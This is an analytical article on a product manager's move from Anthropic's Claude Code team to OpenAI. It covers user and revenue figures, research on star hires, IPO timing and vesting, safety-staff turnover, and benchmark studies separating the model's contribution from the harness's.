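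The two meanings are connected in OpenAI's history. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a recorded conversation, Altman recalls that the company thought GPT-3 was fairly impressive but couldn't work out what to do with it. OpenAI also needed much more money to train the next model. The cost of models was heading towards a billion dollars, which he said was hard to justify "as a pure science experiment", so OpenAI started looking for a business that could pay for them.

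### Counting the billion

The figure of a billion comes from OpenAI's 13 August 2026 announcement of a new chief revenue officer. The company said its products reached more than one billion weekly active users and more than two million businesses. A weekly active user is normally someone who has used a product at least once in seven days, so a person who asks for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs Codex all week.

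Eight months earlier the total was 800 million, so it grew about 25 percent to reach a billion. Fidji Simo gave the earlier figure in *Joining OpenAI at 10*, on the company's tenth anniversary in December 2025, and also reported one million business customers. An interviewer on the podcast BG2Pod later put the total at 900 million, and Nick Turley replied that about 10 percent of the world was using OpenAI's products, which left 90 percent to go.

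The phrase "twice as many as a year ago" in the August announcement probably refers only to businesses. If users had also doubled, OpenAI would have had about 500 million in August 2025, gained 300 million by December, and then gained only 200 million in the next eight months.

董 reports that Sottiaux gave a higher figure of about 1.2 billion users after DevDay at the end of September, without specifying whether it was weekly or monthly. A monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one for the same product, because it includes people who use it only every few weeks. So the difference between 1 billion and 1.2 billion may not reflect any growth.

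OpenAI hadn't planned for an audience like this. Turley told BG2Pod that ChatGPT was free at first because it was a demo that the company meant to shut down after a month. When it became popular, OpenAI ran short of capacity and introduced subscriptions as a graceful way to turn some people away. Most people got used to a free service that answers questions.

### The super app

OpenAI plans to change that habit with the super app, which would put its main products behind one interface. Drawing on a Financial Times report, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's planned 'superapp' gets closer as one employee says 'chat is dead'* that ChatGPT is meant to lead free users towards things they might pay for, including Codex. The new version would encourage them to try coding, image generation and other companies' applications. Wheatley was unimpressed by the technology and called the project "a packaging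 and revenue play".

The name invites comparison with WeChat and Alipay, the Chinese apps through which hundreds of millions of people pay, shop and send messages. The companies behind those apps built much of the infrastructure they run on. *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT’s Biggest Transformation Yet*, a profile of Sottiaux, points out that Americans already have email accounts, credit cards and payment apps, so OpenAI has to connect to services that other companies own. An agent could plausibly do this, because it can use a website or write a small program to reach the services the user already has.

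Sottiaux said in the profile that building the super app mostly meant turning Codex into a general-purpose agent and merging it into ChatGPT. Someone who asks for an expense report would never see the code that Codex writes to produce it. EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* similarly describes Codex as the foundation for both consumer and business products. The Codex team had only about 40 people two months before the profile appeared, though the project gained resources as OpenAI closed other projects.

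OpenAI had tried to turn chat users into agent users before. In 2025 it launched Operator, which tried to navigate websites for the user and later became ChatGPT Agent. Few people adopted either one. Sottiaux blamed the models of the time, which were so unreliable that OpenAI had to heavily restrict the agents. According to the profile, consumers also didn't really know what to ask for. Better models solve the reliability problem but may do little to help people think of tasks. A programmer has a list of bugs to hand to an agent, while someone who uses ChatGPT for casual questions may have no task in mind. Sottiaux's answer was to build the user's confidence with small jobs and have ChatGPT suggest larger ones. Wu worked on this kind of product problem with Cowork.

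The number of people using agents grew quickly in 2026. TMTPost reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About 20 percent of them, or roughly a million people, were not developers. By DevDay on 29 September, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million. Because that total includes ChatGPT Work, it doesn't show how fast Codex itself grew. It is also only about 3.5 percent of a billion.

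Codex had spread unevenly. ClawBeat's *OpenAI is building AI agents for everything. Will everyone use them?* (2026), a summary of an August TechCrunch article, reports that 98 percent of OpenAI's employees used Codex, compared with 17 percent of its organisational subscribers and less than 1 percent of its individual subscribers. OpenAI's staff can use the tool freely and have good reason to, but less than 1 percent is still very low for people who already pay for a subscription. OpenAI is trying to reach these individual subscribers with ChatGPT Work, a modified version of Codex that connects to email, Slack and similar services and is included in the cheapest paid plan.

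The shared allowance that OpenAI announced for December may also help. It covers the Plus, Pro and Business plans, and OpenAI measures it in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A Plus subscriber who never writes code leaves her Codex allowance unused under separate limits, but she can use all of a shared one on whichever product she finds useful. However, an agent may read dozens of files to finish one job, and a long job could leave her with little for the advanced chat features she was paying for. She might then buy a bigger plan, or decide that agents waste her allowance. The change does not cover free users, who are presumably most of the billion.

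Anthropic had merged its own chat and office agent in September, so OpenAI's plan isn't original, but OpenAI has more users. Persuading another 1 percent of a billion weekly users to try an agent would add 10 million people, more than a quarter of the combined total OpenAI announced at DevDay. Small improvements in how ChatGPT introduces its agent could therefore matter a great deal, which is the best argument that a product manager like Wu is worth more to OpenAI than to almost any other company.

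### Reach is not revenue

The obvious objection is that Anthropic makes a great deal of money from far fewer people. According to TMTPost, its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion for the first three quarters, so the third quarter brought in more than the first half of the year. For comparison, we assume that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, by its own way of counting.

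Those two numbers would exaggerate the gap, because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a bank buys $100 of AI services through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic would count the full $100 as revenue, whereas OpenAI would normally count only the $80 it receives. The size of the exaggeration depends on how much OpenAI sells through partners.

If counting those sales in full added a hypothetical 40 percent to OpenAI's total, its third-quarter revenue by Anthropic's method would be about $14 billion. Anthropic would still lead with a much smaller audience, but by about 20 percent instead of 70 percent.

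Dividing the assumed $10 billion by a billion weekly users gives about $10 per user for the quarter, or a little over $3 a month. That overstates the revenue from a typical person, because businesses bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Brockman. If that was also true in the third quarter, everyone else would have brought in less than $5 billion, or under $5 each over the three months.

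Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, gives figures for spending per user on Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. According to TMTPost, users on that plan who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter. Among those who did use it, the top 5 percent by spending averaged about 20 times as much. That is an average of up to about $1,500 a month, or $4,500 over the quarter. On the assumed figure for OpenAI, 450 average weekly users brought in $4,500 over the same period.

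The comparison is lopsided because it sets some of Anthropic's heaviest users against an average that includes everyone who uses ChatGPT for free. The $1,500 figure covers 5% of Claude Code users on the enterprise plan, and TMTPost doesn't say how many there are in total. OpenAI presumably has some very heavy Codex customers too. Anthropic also chose which statistics to put in a document meant to sell shares. Heavy users need a lot of computing, so high revenue from them doesn't guarantee a high profit. A fairer comparison might use the office workers who don't use Claude Code. At up to $75 a month, they could still bring in about 20 times OpenAI's estimated average, but they are paying customers at large organisations, and most of OpenAI's billion users are not.

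The difference matters for a plan that depends on converting free users. If 1 percent of a billion people began paying OpenAI $20 a month, it would collect $200 million a month, or $600 million a quarter, adding 6 percent to the assumed $10 billion. Anthropic could collect the same amount from about 133,000 people who each spent $1,500 a month. It would be hard to find that many people willing to spend so much, and also hard to persuade 10 million consumers to pay for something they have been getting free.

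Wu had seen the other approach work. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) had passed $2.5 billion. 快科技, citing Anthropic, reports that this was more than double the figure at the start of the year, and that business subscriptions had quadrupled. The later prospectus didn't give an updated revenue figure for Claude Code, so its share of the $17 billion is unknown.

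### How a large audience could pay

Advertising is one way to earn money from people who will never subscribe. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang on building the ChatGPT advertising product, with Codex agents writing all the code. The article's title calls it a $100 million product built in six weeks. That is ten cents per user for a billion users. The business was new and may grow a lot, but at that size it was more a promising experiment than a way to pay for agents.

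Falling costs would help more. An agent uses much more computing than a chatbot does for a short answer, and OpenAI doesn't have computing to spare. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says demand is so high that the company would find it very hard to sustain two separate lines of models. If an agent's job costs OpenAI 50 cents and a user asks for ten jobs a month, that user costs $15 a quarter, more than the $10 in the earlier estimate. If the cost per job fell to a tenth, the user would cost $1.50 a quarter, and OpenAI could afford to give many more people an agent.

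Sottiaux expects something like this. 董 reports that he told developers to imagine everything getting about ten times better within a year, with much cheaper and faster models, though he has an interest in saying so. People may also give agents longer jobs if they become cheaper. Sottiaux predicted that agents would soon take most actions on the internet, according to nextbigwhat's *OpenAI's head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026), and he warned that services such as Notion would face heavy traffic from them. Much of that work would also run on OpenAI's computers. Anthropic would benefit from cheaper computing too, and could use its savings to offer more to free users.

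A more immediate reply is that sales to businesses are growing. OpenAI doesn't have to make its money directly from consumers if their familiarity with ChatGPT leads their employers to buy it. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes how people first used ChatGPT for private matters, such as preparing for a doctor's appointment, and then took it to work to improve drafts or check spreadsheets. Sarah Friar argues in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company's reach among consumers and businesses gives new capabilities "a direct route to customers". Dots follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* offers a personal agent to individuals and specialist agents to organisations.

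There is some support for this view. OpenAI's business customers roughly doubled between December 2025 and August 2026, and an employee who already knows ChatGPT needs less training to use ChatGPT Work. But private habits may not have caused the doubling, since the people who choose a company's software also care about price, security and whether the agent does the job well. OpenAI also had at least 800 million weekly users when Simo warned her staff earlier in 2026 that Anthropic was gaining among businesses, so its large user base hadn't prevented those gains.

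Back then, though, most of those users could bring only a chatbot to work. An accountant who liked ChatGPT at home could ask it to explain a formula, but would have needed Codex, a tool for programmers, to have an agent rebuild the whole spreadsheet. ChatGPT Work was only a few months old when Wu joined, so OpenAI had barely begun to learn how many people who asked ChatGPT questions would also give it work to do.

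## The view that one hire changes little

Wu's move may not matter much to either company, even if she is very good at her job and OpenAI's audience is as large as it reports. She is one manager, and both companies' main products were already in daily use when she changed employers. A sceptic would expect them to carry on much as before.

### What stayed at Anthropic

Cherny, who built the first version of Claude Code and, by Wu's account, set its direction months ahead, stayed at Anthropic. TMTPost instead says Wu was responsible for the product's direction and Cherny for engineering, which would make her a bigger loss. But engineers came up with many of the features themselves, and a team like that depends less on its product manager than one that waits for specifications.

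Anthropic also kept its models, and Claude Code relies on them more as they improve. In July, Shihipar said the team had cut the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends to the model, by more than 80 percent for the newest Claude models. The team no longer needed most of those instructions.

Customers also had no reason to leave because of a change in management. However, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026), about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. That figure covers much more than Claude Code, but it suggests that many customers could quickly move work to a rival if the product got worse.

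The shared allowance and the test combining chat with ChatGPT Work were both public before Wu arrived at OpenAI, so much of what ChatGPT users see over the following months will be other people's work.

Claude Code's own history weakens this argument. It began as one engineer's experiment, which most of his colleagues ignored. One person can change a product that hardly exists yet much more than one that millions of people use every week. So the sceptics are probably right about Codex as it stood in November, but their argument is weaker for newer products such as Dots and ChatGPT Work.

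### Research on stars who change firms

There is unusually good data on this question from investment banks, because the trade magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks their stock analysts every year. For *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria followed 1,052 top-ranked analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. Among those who changed banks, 46 percent did poorly in the following year. After a move, performance fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later.

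*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that analysts who moved alone or to a bank with weaker resources did worst. Analysts who moved between comparable banks saw their performance decline for about two years. Those who brought colleagues showed no significant drop.

An analyst's success evidently depends partly on colleagues, data and routines that stay behind after a move, and Wu's probably does too. But several people from Anthropic joined OpenAI that autumn, and if they end up working together, her case will look more like the team moves. The comparison with analysts is loose, because they do much the same job at every bank, whereas Wu took a broader one. Nobody ranks product managers each year, either, so outsiders may never be able to tell whether her performance changed.

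How much a departure harms a firm seems to depend on where the person goes. In *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?*, Benjamin Campbell, Martin Ganco and colleagues (2012) used linked records of employers and employees in American legal services. They found that departures did more damage when people left to start a new firm than when they joined an established competitor. Former OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, but Wu joined an established company, so the study gives some support to the view that Anthropic will cope. However, the study covers legal services, where lawyers who leave often take clients with them, and a product manager can't do that in the same way.

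### Moves in the other direction

Anthropic was also hiring well-known people in 2026. On 19 May, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, announced that he had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge and abilities. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects* that he was to start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He had left OpenAI in 2024 to start an education company, although the headline suggests he came straight from there.

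Clive Chan moved directly from OpenAI to Anthropic. He was the second person OpenAI hired for its custom chip programme and spent about 2.4 years there. He announced his move on 6 June and praised Anthropic's talent, values and ambition. Max Schwarzer, an OpenAI researcher, also joined Anthropic during the year, as did Addy Osmani, an engineer known for his work on Google's Chrome browser. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had made the same move by July.

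These names refute the idea that talent was flowing only from Anthropic to OpenAI, but they don't show which company gained more. Newspapers report the moves of people who are already famous or who announce them on X, and miss most of the others. A proper comparison would need the number of people who moved each way, the size of each company, and some idea of what the people did. Counting each departure equally would be meaningless, because Chan's experience with chips might affect Anthropic's costs years from now, while Wu's decisions could reach ChatGPT users within months.

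### The stock market listing

The timing of the departures attracted more attention than the number who left. Wu and two colleagues left the Claude Code team when Anthropic was about to go public, and TMTPost asked whether they didn't want to wait for the money.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's listing | Claude Code staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft filed with the regulator | |
| 23–24 October | | Morris and Shihipar leave |
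| 26 October | Filing made public | |
| 30 October | | Wu's last working day |
| 10 November | Expected price set at $70 to $78 a share | Wu has already announced her OpenAI job |
| 19 November | Trading begins; offer price is $83 | |
| 26 November | | Shihipar announces his OpenAI job |

Anthropic (2026) announced the confidential draft nearly five months before the public filing, so staff could already see that a listing was likely, though they couldn't know its date or price.

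Whether leaving cost them anything depends mainly on vesting, the process by which employees earn shares over time. Suppose an employee who joined in August 2024 had a grant of 48,000 shares that vested at 1,000 a month. By the end of October 2026 she would have earned about 26,000 and would normally give up the other 22,000. Waiting three more weeks for the first day of trading would have earned her at most another 1,000, so leaving just before the listing would have cost her little more than leaving just after it.

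Private companies often also make staff wait to receive their shares until the company goes public or is bought. Some grants let people who leave before then keep what they have earned, and others don't. The terms of Wu's grant aren't public, and it isn't known whether her two weeks at Cursor's maker in 2025 affected them. Claims that she had already secured her options, or that she gave up a fortune, are speculation.

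Anthropic's lock-up, the agreement that stops insiders from selling for a time after a listing, was fairly loose. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the 10 November version of the filing capped these sales at 10 percent of the group's locked-up securities and attached other conditions. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million shares, from a wider set of holders, were due for release on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February.

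Former employees were thus in the same group as current ones. If the cap applied evenly, a current or former employee with 10,000 vested shares could have sold 1,000 of them on 19 November for $83,000 at the offer price.

Nobody choosing a leaving date in October could have known what the shares would be worth on any of those days. The shares first traded at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

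Anyone who left in October did miss out on a special class of employee stock, though it had no cash value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to create the stock once the offering was complete. It would carry a vote on certain limited matters but no right to profits.

The listing may still have influenced people's decisions more generally. Someone who expects to be rich soon can afford to take a risk or a long holiday. On the first day of trading, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many would leave in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* But everyone with valuable shares had the same prospect of wealth, including the people who stayed, so it can't explain why these three left when they did.

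### Did the departures reveal trouble at Anthropic?

Some readers took the departures as a sign that something had gone wrong at Anthropic. Its revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, much more slowly than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use. He says people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. An engineer who works with these models all day would notice such a shift before investors.

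That makes the theory plausible, but the parting comments of the people who left didn't support it. Morris called leaving his friends, the product and the company's mission the hardest decision of his career, and joked that he would finally have time to play *GTA 6*. Shihipar said he identified deeply with the mission. Farewell messages are usually polite, so this is only weak evidence against the theory. Mowshowitz himself expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

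A cluster of departures is also less unusual than it looks. If a team of 100 people loses 15 a year, each for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing three or more in a given month is about 13 percent, and the chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 80 percent. The real size of the Claude Code team and its usual turnover would change these numbers. The calculation also ignores how prominent the three were and the fact that colleagues often influence each other. Still, a healthy team could easily lose a few people within ten days.

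爱范儿 presents the staff losses and the fall in Anthropic's share price as parts of a run of bad luck, but its explanation for the fall is mostly technical. Underwriters who have sold extra shares can buy them back in the market, which helps to hold the price up. Morgan Stanley, which was responsible for stabilising the price, had instead used its option to take the extra shares from Anthropic, early and in full, so that support was gone. Shihipar's new job can't have caused the fall, since he announced it two days after the shares closed below the offer price.

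### The argument about loyalty

After Shihipar's announcement, a commenter online accused him of hypocrisy, writing that people who really believed in safe AI wouldn't switch companies and that he had done it for the money. Shihipar replied that he believed in a race to the top and that one dominant company was good for nobody. Anthropic's leaders have long used "race to the top" to describe their own strategy, in which a company that adopts better safety practices pressures its competitors to do the same. 爱范儿 dismissed the reply as polished public relations.

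The accusation deserves a serious answer, because OpenAI struggled to keep its safety staff in 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety, left in July as it merged safety with research. In October, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and said AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Someone who had joined Anthropic for its mission would have had good reason to hesitate before moving to OpenAI.

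But some sincere believers have switched, contrary to the commenter's claim. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI to study whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that staff had been free to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but if their account is accurate, it shows that a person can go there for the sake of safety and that the company can cut that work short.

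Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, made a similar choice in September. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined the nonprofit's board because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. His reasoning doesn't easily apply to Shihipar, who builds products, because a better coding agent mainly helps OpenAI compete, whereas Christiano's job is to oversee safety.

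The accusation also assumes that Anthropic is clearly the safer place to work. Anthropic's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against its stockholders' financial interests, but doesn't specify how much profit it should give up. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that the company won't slow its frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

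Some evidence supports Shihipar's reply. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access much like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with four outside organisations, including METR. That looks like a race to the top, although OpenAI may already have been planning it. OpenAI also did this without Shihipar, before he announced his move.

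Competition can also make a company less careful, because a stronger rival gives it more reason to hurry. Robinson complained that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Shihipar's point about dominance is a better argument for having several strong companies than for joining OpenAI, and he could have used it to explain a move to Google or a decision to stay. OpenAI already had far more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic had more revenue, so it isn't obvious which of them needed help to keep the other in check.

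None of this shows what Wu thought. She has not made Shihipar's argument in public, and in her posts she gave different reasons for admiring OpenAI. If she kept any Anthropic shares, she still has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, even though she now works for a competitor.

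## Does the model or the product around it decide the contest?

The three views of Wu's move differ on why customers pick one coding agent over another. If OpenAI hired her for product skill it lacked, Codex should do worse than Claude Code even with an equally good model, and should catch up as the product improves. If the move was about reaching ChatGPT's audience, an agent's success depends more on how many people come across it in an app they already use, and OpenAI should gain most among people who don't program. A sceptic about the hire expects customers to switch agents for new models and lower prices, whoever manages the product.

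### Where the two products stood in late 2026

Some of the best data on businesses come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. Ramp tracks more than 85,000 American firms and checks whether each one paid an AI company anything in a given month, so a firm with two ChatGPT subscriptions counts the same as one with a thousand engineers on Codex. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the results for October. Ramp also has a tool that tracks what firms spend on tokens, but fewer firms use it. Amplifying (2026) instead counts the code that agents have visibly contributed to public projects.

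| Measure | Date in 2026 | Anthropic or Claude Code | OpenAI or Codex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms paying the company for any AI product | October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |
| Share of spending on tokens | Week to 23 October | 60.5% | 35.1% | Ramp |
| Share of tokens used | Week to 23 October | 59.8% | 37.2% | Ramp |
| Weekly downloads from npm, a public software registry | Mid-2026 | 16.9 million | 15.7 million | Amplifying |
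| Share of visible public code output, 22 agents | 30 November | 83% | Not comparable | Amplifying |

Anthropic leads in every row, but its margin ranges from a few percent to overwhelming. The 83 percent is the least reliable figure for this comparison. Claude Code signs the changes it makes and Codex doesn't, so Amplifying can count only the Codex pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that come from its cloud version. Download counts can overstate use, because automated systems and frequent updates can make one user look like many.

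The spending shares also change a lot. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had 51.3 percent and OpenAI 44.2 percent. Much of the change came from prices, since the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42 percent in those weeks and Anthropic's by 16 percent. Anthropic's share of the tokens used rose by less than four points. Kharazian's monthly figures show the opposite trend, with token spending growing 2.1 percent at OpenAI in October and 0.5 percent at Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* described a similar contest in July.

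Independent rankings compare how well the agents work. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives each agent three attempts at each of 322 tasks, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The tasks are 66 jobs in a terminal, 124 questions about how a codebase works, and 132 changes to real open-source projects, which are graded on whether a maintainer would accept them. In the November version, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 and Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53, according to the company's *Claude Code vs. Codex*. The two tied on the terminal jobs.

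Claude Code costs three times as much as Codex in that comparison, at $15.47 a task against $5.12, but the two cost about the same at a score of 53. Fable reaches that score for $2.89 on a lower effort setting, and Astra can reach it for $3.20. Claude Code users can also pay $7.51 for a score of 58, on an effort setting still below the one in that comparison. Codex is cheaper for someone who will accept a score of 52, which GPT-6.1 Sol reaches for $1.51.

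*Claude CodeとCodex*, the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' comparison, shows the two products tied at 67 on the version of the benchmark used in July and August. On the next version, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Code ahead, 68 to 65. The tasks changed between versions, so it isn't certain that Codex lost ground.

Other rankings differ on who leads. On 2 September, the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) published scores for 17 models, with three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 got 92 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 84 percent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for slightly older models. GPT-5.5 in Codex came first with 28.0 percent on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks.

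### The same model in different harnesses

Each of the Artificial Analysis scores measures a model and a harness together. To find out how much the harness contributes, a tester has to keep the model fixed and change the software around it.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, did this with seven models and three harnesses. The harnesses were Claude Code, its open-source competitor OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The main tasks were real bugs from open-source projects. They also reran combinations with nothing changed, because a model can solve a problem on one run and fail on the next.

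Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13 percent of the 45 hardest tasks, the same share as a second run in the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The weakest model solved only 10 or 11 in Claude Code, so changing the model made far more difference than changing the harness.

Some pairings were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses on a larger set of easier tasks, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs varied more. The most expensive harness cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another.

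Liu and Han also cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness, tested with a fixed model, produced no significant gain and nearly doubled token use. This result counts against the idea that OpenAI needs someone who can release features quickly, although many releases are meant to add convenience and wouldn't affect a test score.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's harnesses with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent with OpenAI's Codex and 54.4 percent with the neutral harness. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent with Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent with the neutral one. Neither difference between harnesses is distinguishable from chance, but a test of this size could easily miss a real effect of five points.

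The largest comparison supports the model more strongly. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in its maker's harness and in a neutral one called Terminus-2. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. But their models went from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, a wider range than someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex would consider.

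*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with harnesses causing 7.8 times as much variance as models. In six of nine comparisons, a different harness reversed the order of two models. The variances correspond to typical differences of about 4.3 points between harnesses and 1.5 between models. The models were so close that a modest difference in harness could outweigh the gap between them, and one of the harnesses was a basic baseline.

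Both results can be right, because the answer depends on which models and harnesses are tested. Anthropic and OpenAI both have excellent models and mature harnesses, so neither factor is likely to produce a huge gap between them on ordinary tasks. The harness matters more when the work barely fits into what the model can read at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found large gains there from a harness that shortened old search results and command output as space ran out. With plenty of space, the results were mostly close.

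### Splitting one gain between model and harness

Artificial Analysis ran the same two models in both products, which makes it possible to tell how much of a gain comes from the model and how much from the harness. The models were GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models.

| Model | Score in Claude Code | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39 | 28 |
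| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 26 |

Suppose a developer switches from Luna in Codex to GLM in Claude Code, and her score rises 13 points, from 26 to 39. Changing the model first adds 2 points, and changing the harness then adds 11. In the opposite order, changing the harness lowers the score by 4 points, and changing the model then raises it by 17.

The usual way to settle this is to average the two orders. This attributes (2 + 17) / 2 = 9.5 points to the model and (11 − 4) / 2 = 3.5 to the harness. But the average hides that Claude Code scores 11 points higher than Codex with one model and 4 points lower with the other. Part of the 11-point lead may also come from setup, because Artificial Analysis used settings published by Z.ai or the harness developer where they existed.

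The same method can't separate the effects of the model and the product around it in the five-point gap between the best versions of the two products. That would require scores for Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, and the comparison includes neither.

### The shrinking system prompt

Harnesses could plausibly matter less as models improve. Shihipar's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, July 2026) details the cut of over 80 percent in Claude Code's system prompt. The team measured no loss on its coding evaluations with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

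Under one of the old instructions, the model was to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Earlier models wrote so many incorrect comments that a strict rule was worth having, even though some complicated code needs a longer explanation. Under the new prompt, the model is to match the style of the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. Following that instruction takes decent judgement, which the newer models have.

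Wu gave another example in an interview published the same month, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The prompt used to require the agent to check every change to a web page by running it, which wastes time when the change is a one-word correction. She said the team had found several instructions that were right in about 90 percent of cases and misleading in the rest.

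These rules were no longer needed, like the to-do reminders the team had deleted earlier, but they could also do harm in unforeseen cases. Older Claude models still get the full prompt. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. Willison points out that the company reported leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of its coding tests and cut costs by at least a third. A rival that had copied Claude Code's prompt in 2025 would have found much of it obsolete a year later.

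The 80 percent figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. Advice on code review and checking went into separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and other instructions went into the descriptions of individual tools. Someone still has to decide where each instruction belongs. The evaluations were also Anthropic's own, and Wu told Willison that the team was never completely confident in a change to the prompt.

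More importantly, the experiment tested only the information the harness gives the model, not what the product offers the user. Wu said Claude Code kept a special tool for editing files because it lets the product display each change neatly for approval. Many new users like the tool, but a coding test would show no reason to keep it because the model could edit files well through the command line.

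She had also seen little use for a feature for controlling a laptop session from a phone. After its release, many users told her they plugged in their laptops every night and supervised Claude Code from the couch. Better judgement in the model doesn't provide remote control, a cheaper subscription or reliable servers. If prompts matter less and the models are nearly equal, these may account for more of the remaining difference between products.

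### What the benchmarks leave out

The costs in the rankings are based on per-token prices, but many people have a subscription, as Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* acknowledges. In mid-2026 both companies sold plans at $20 and $200 a month. According to Amplifying, four or five benchmark tasks would have used up the $20 at per-token prices. Claude's plan limits were shared across a five-hour window, while Codex combined plan limits with credits. A developer who reaches a limit in the middle of the afternoon is better off with a rival that scores five points lower but still works.

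Reliability matters for the same reason. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*, a May newsletter, lists poor service caused by a computing shortage among the threats to Anthropic's lead, and notes that Uber had already spent its entire 2026 AI budget on Claude. Despite these problems, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose from 34.4 percent in April to 43.8 percent in September.

Prices change too quickly for any ranking by cost to last. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in late summer, after both companies announced cuts.

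Customers can respond to all of this because switching is easy. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, called the cost of changing models minimal and said Codex did the same tasks more cheaply. A developer in the online discussion *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* described how he stopped depending on Claude Code. He put his project's instructions in a file with a neutral name, linked to it from the places where each agent looks for instructions, and replaced some automatic triggers with ones that work for any tool. This is a nuisance, but much less work than moving a company to a new database.

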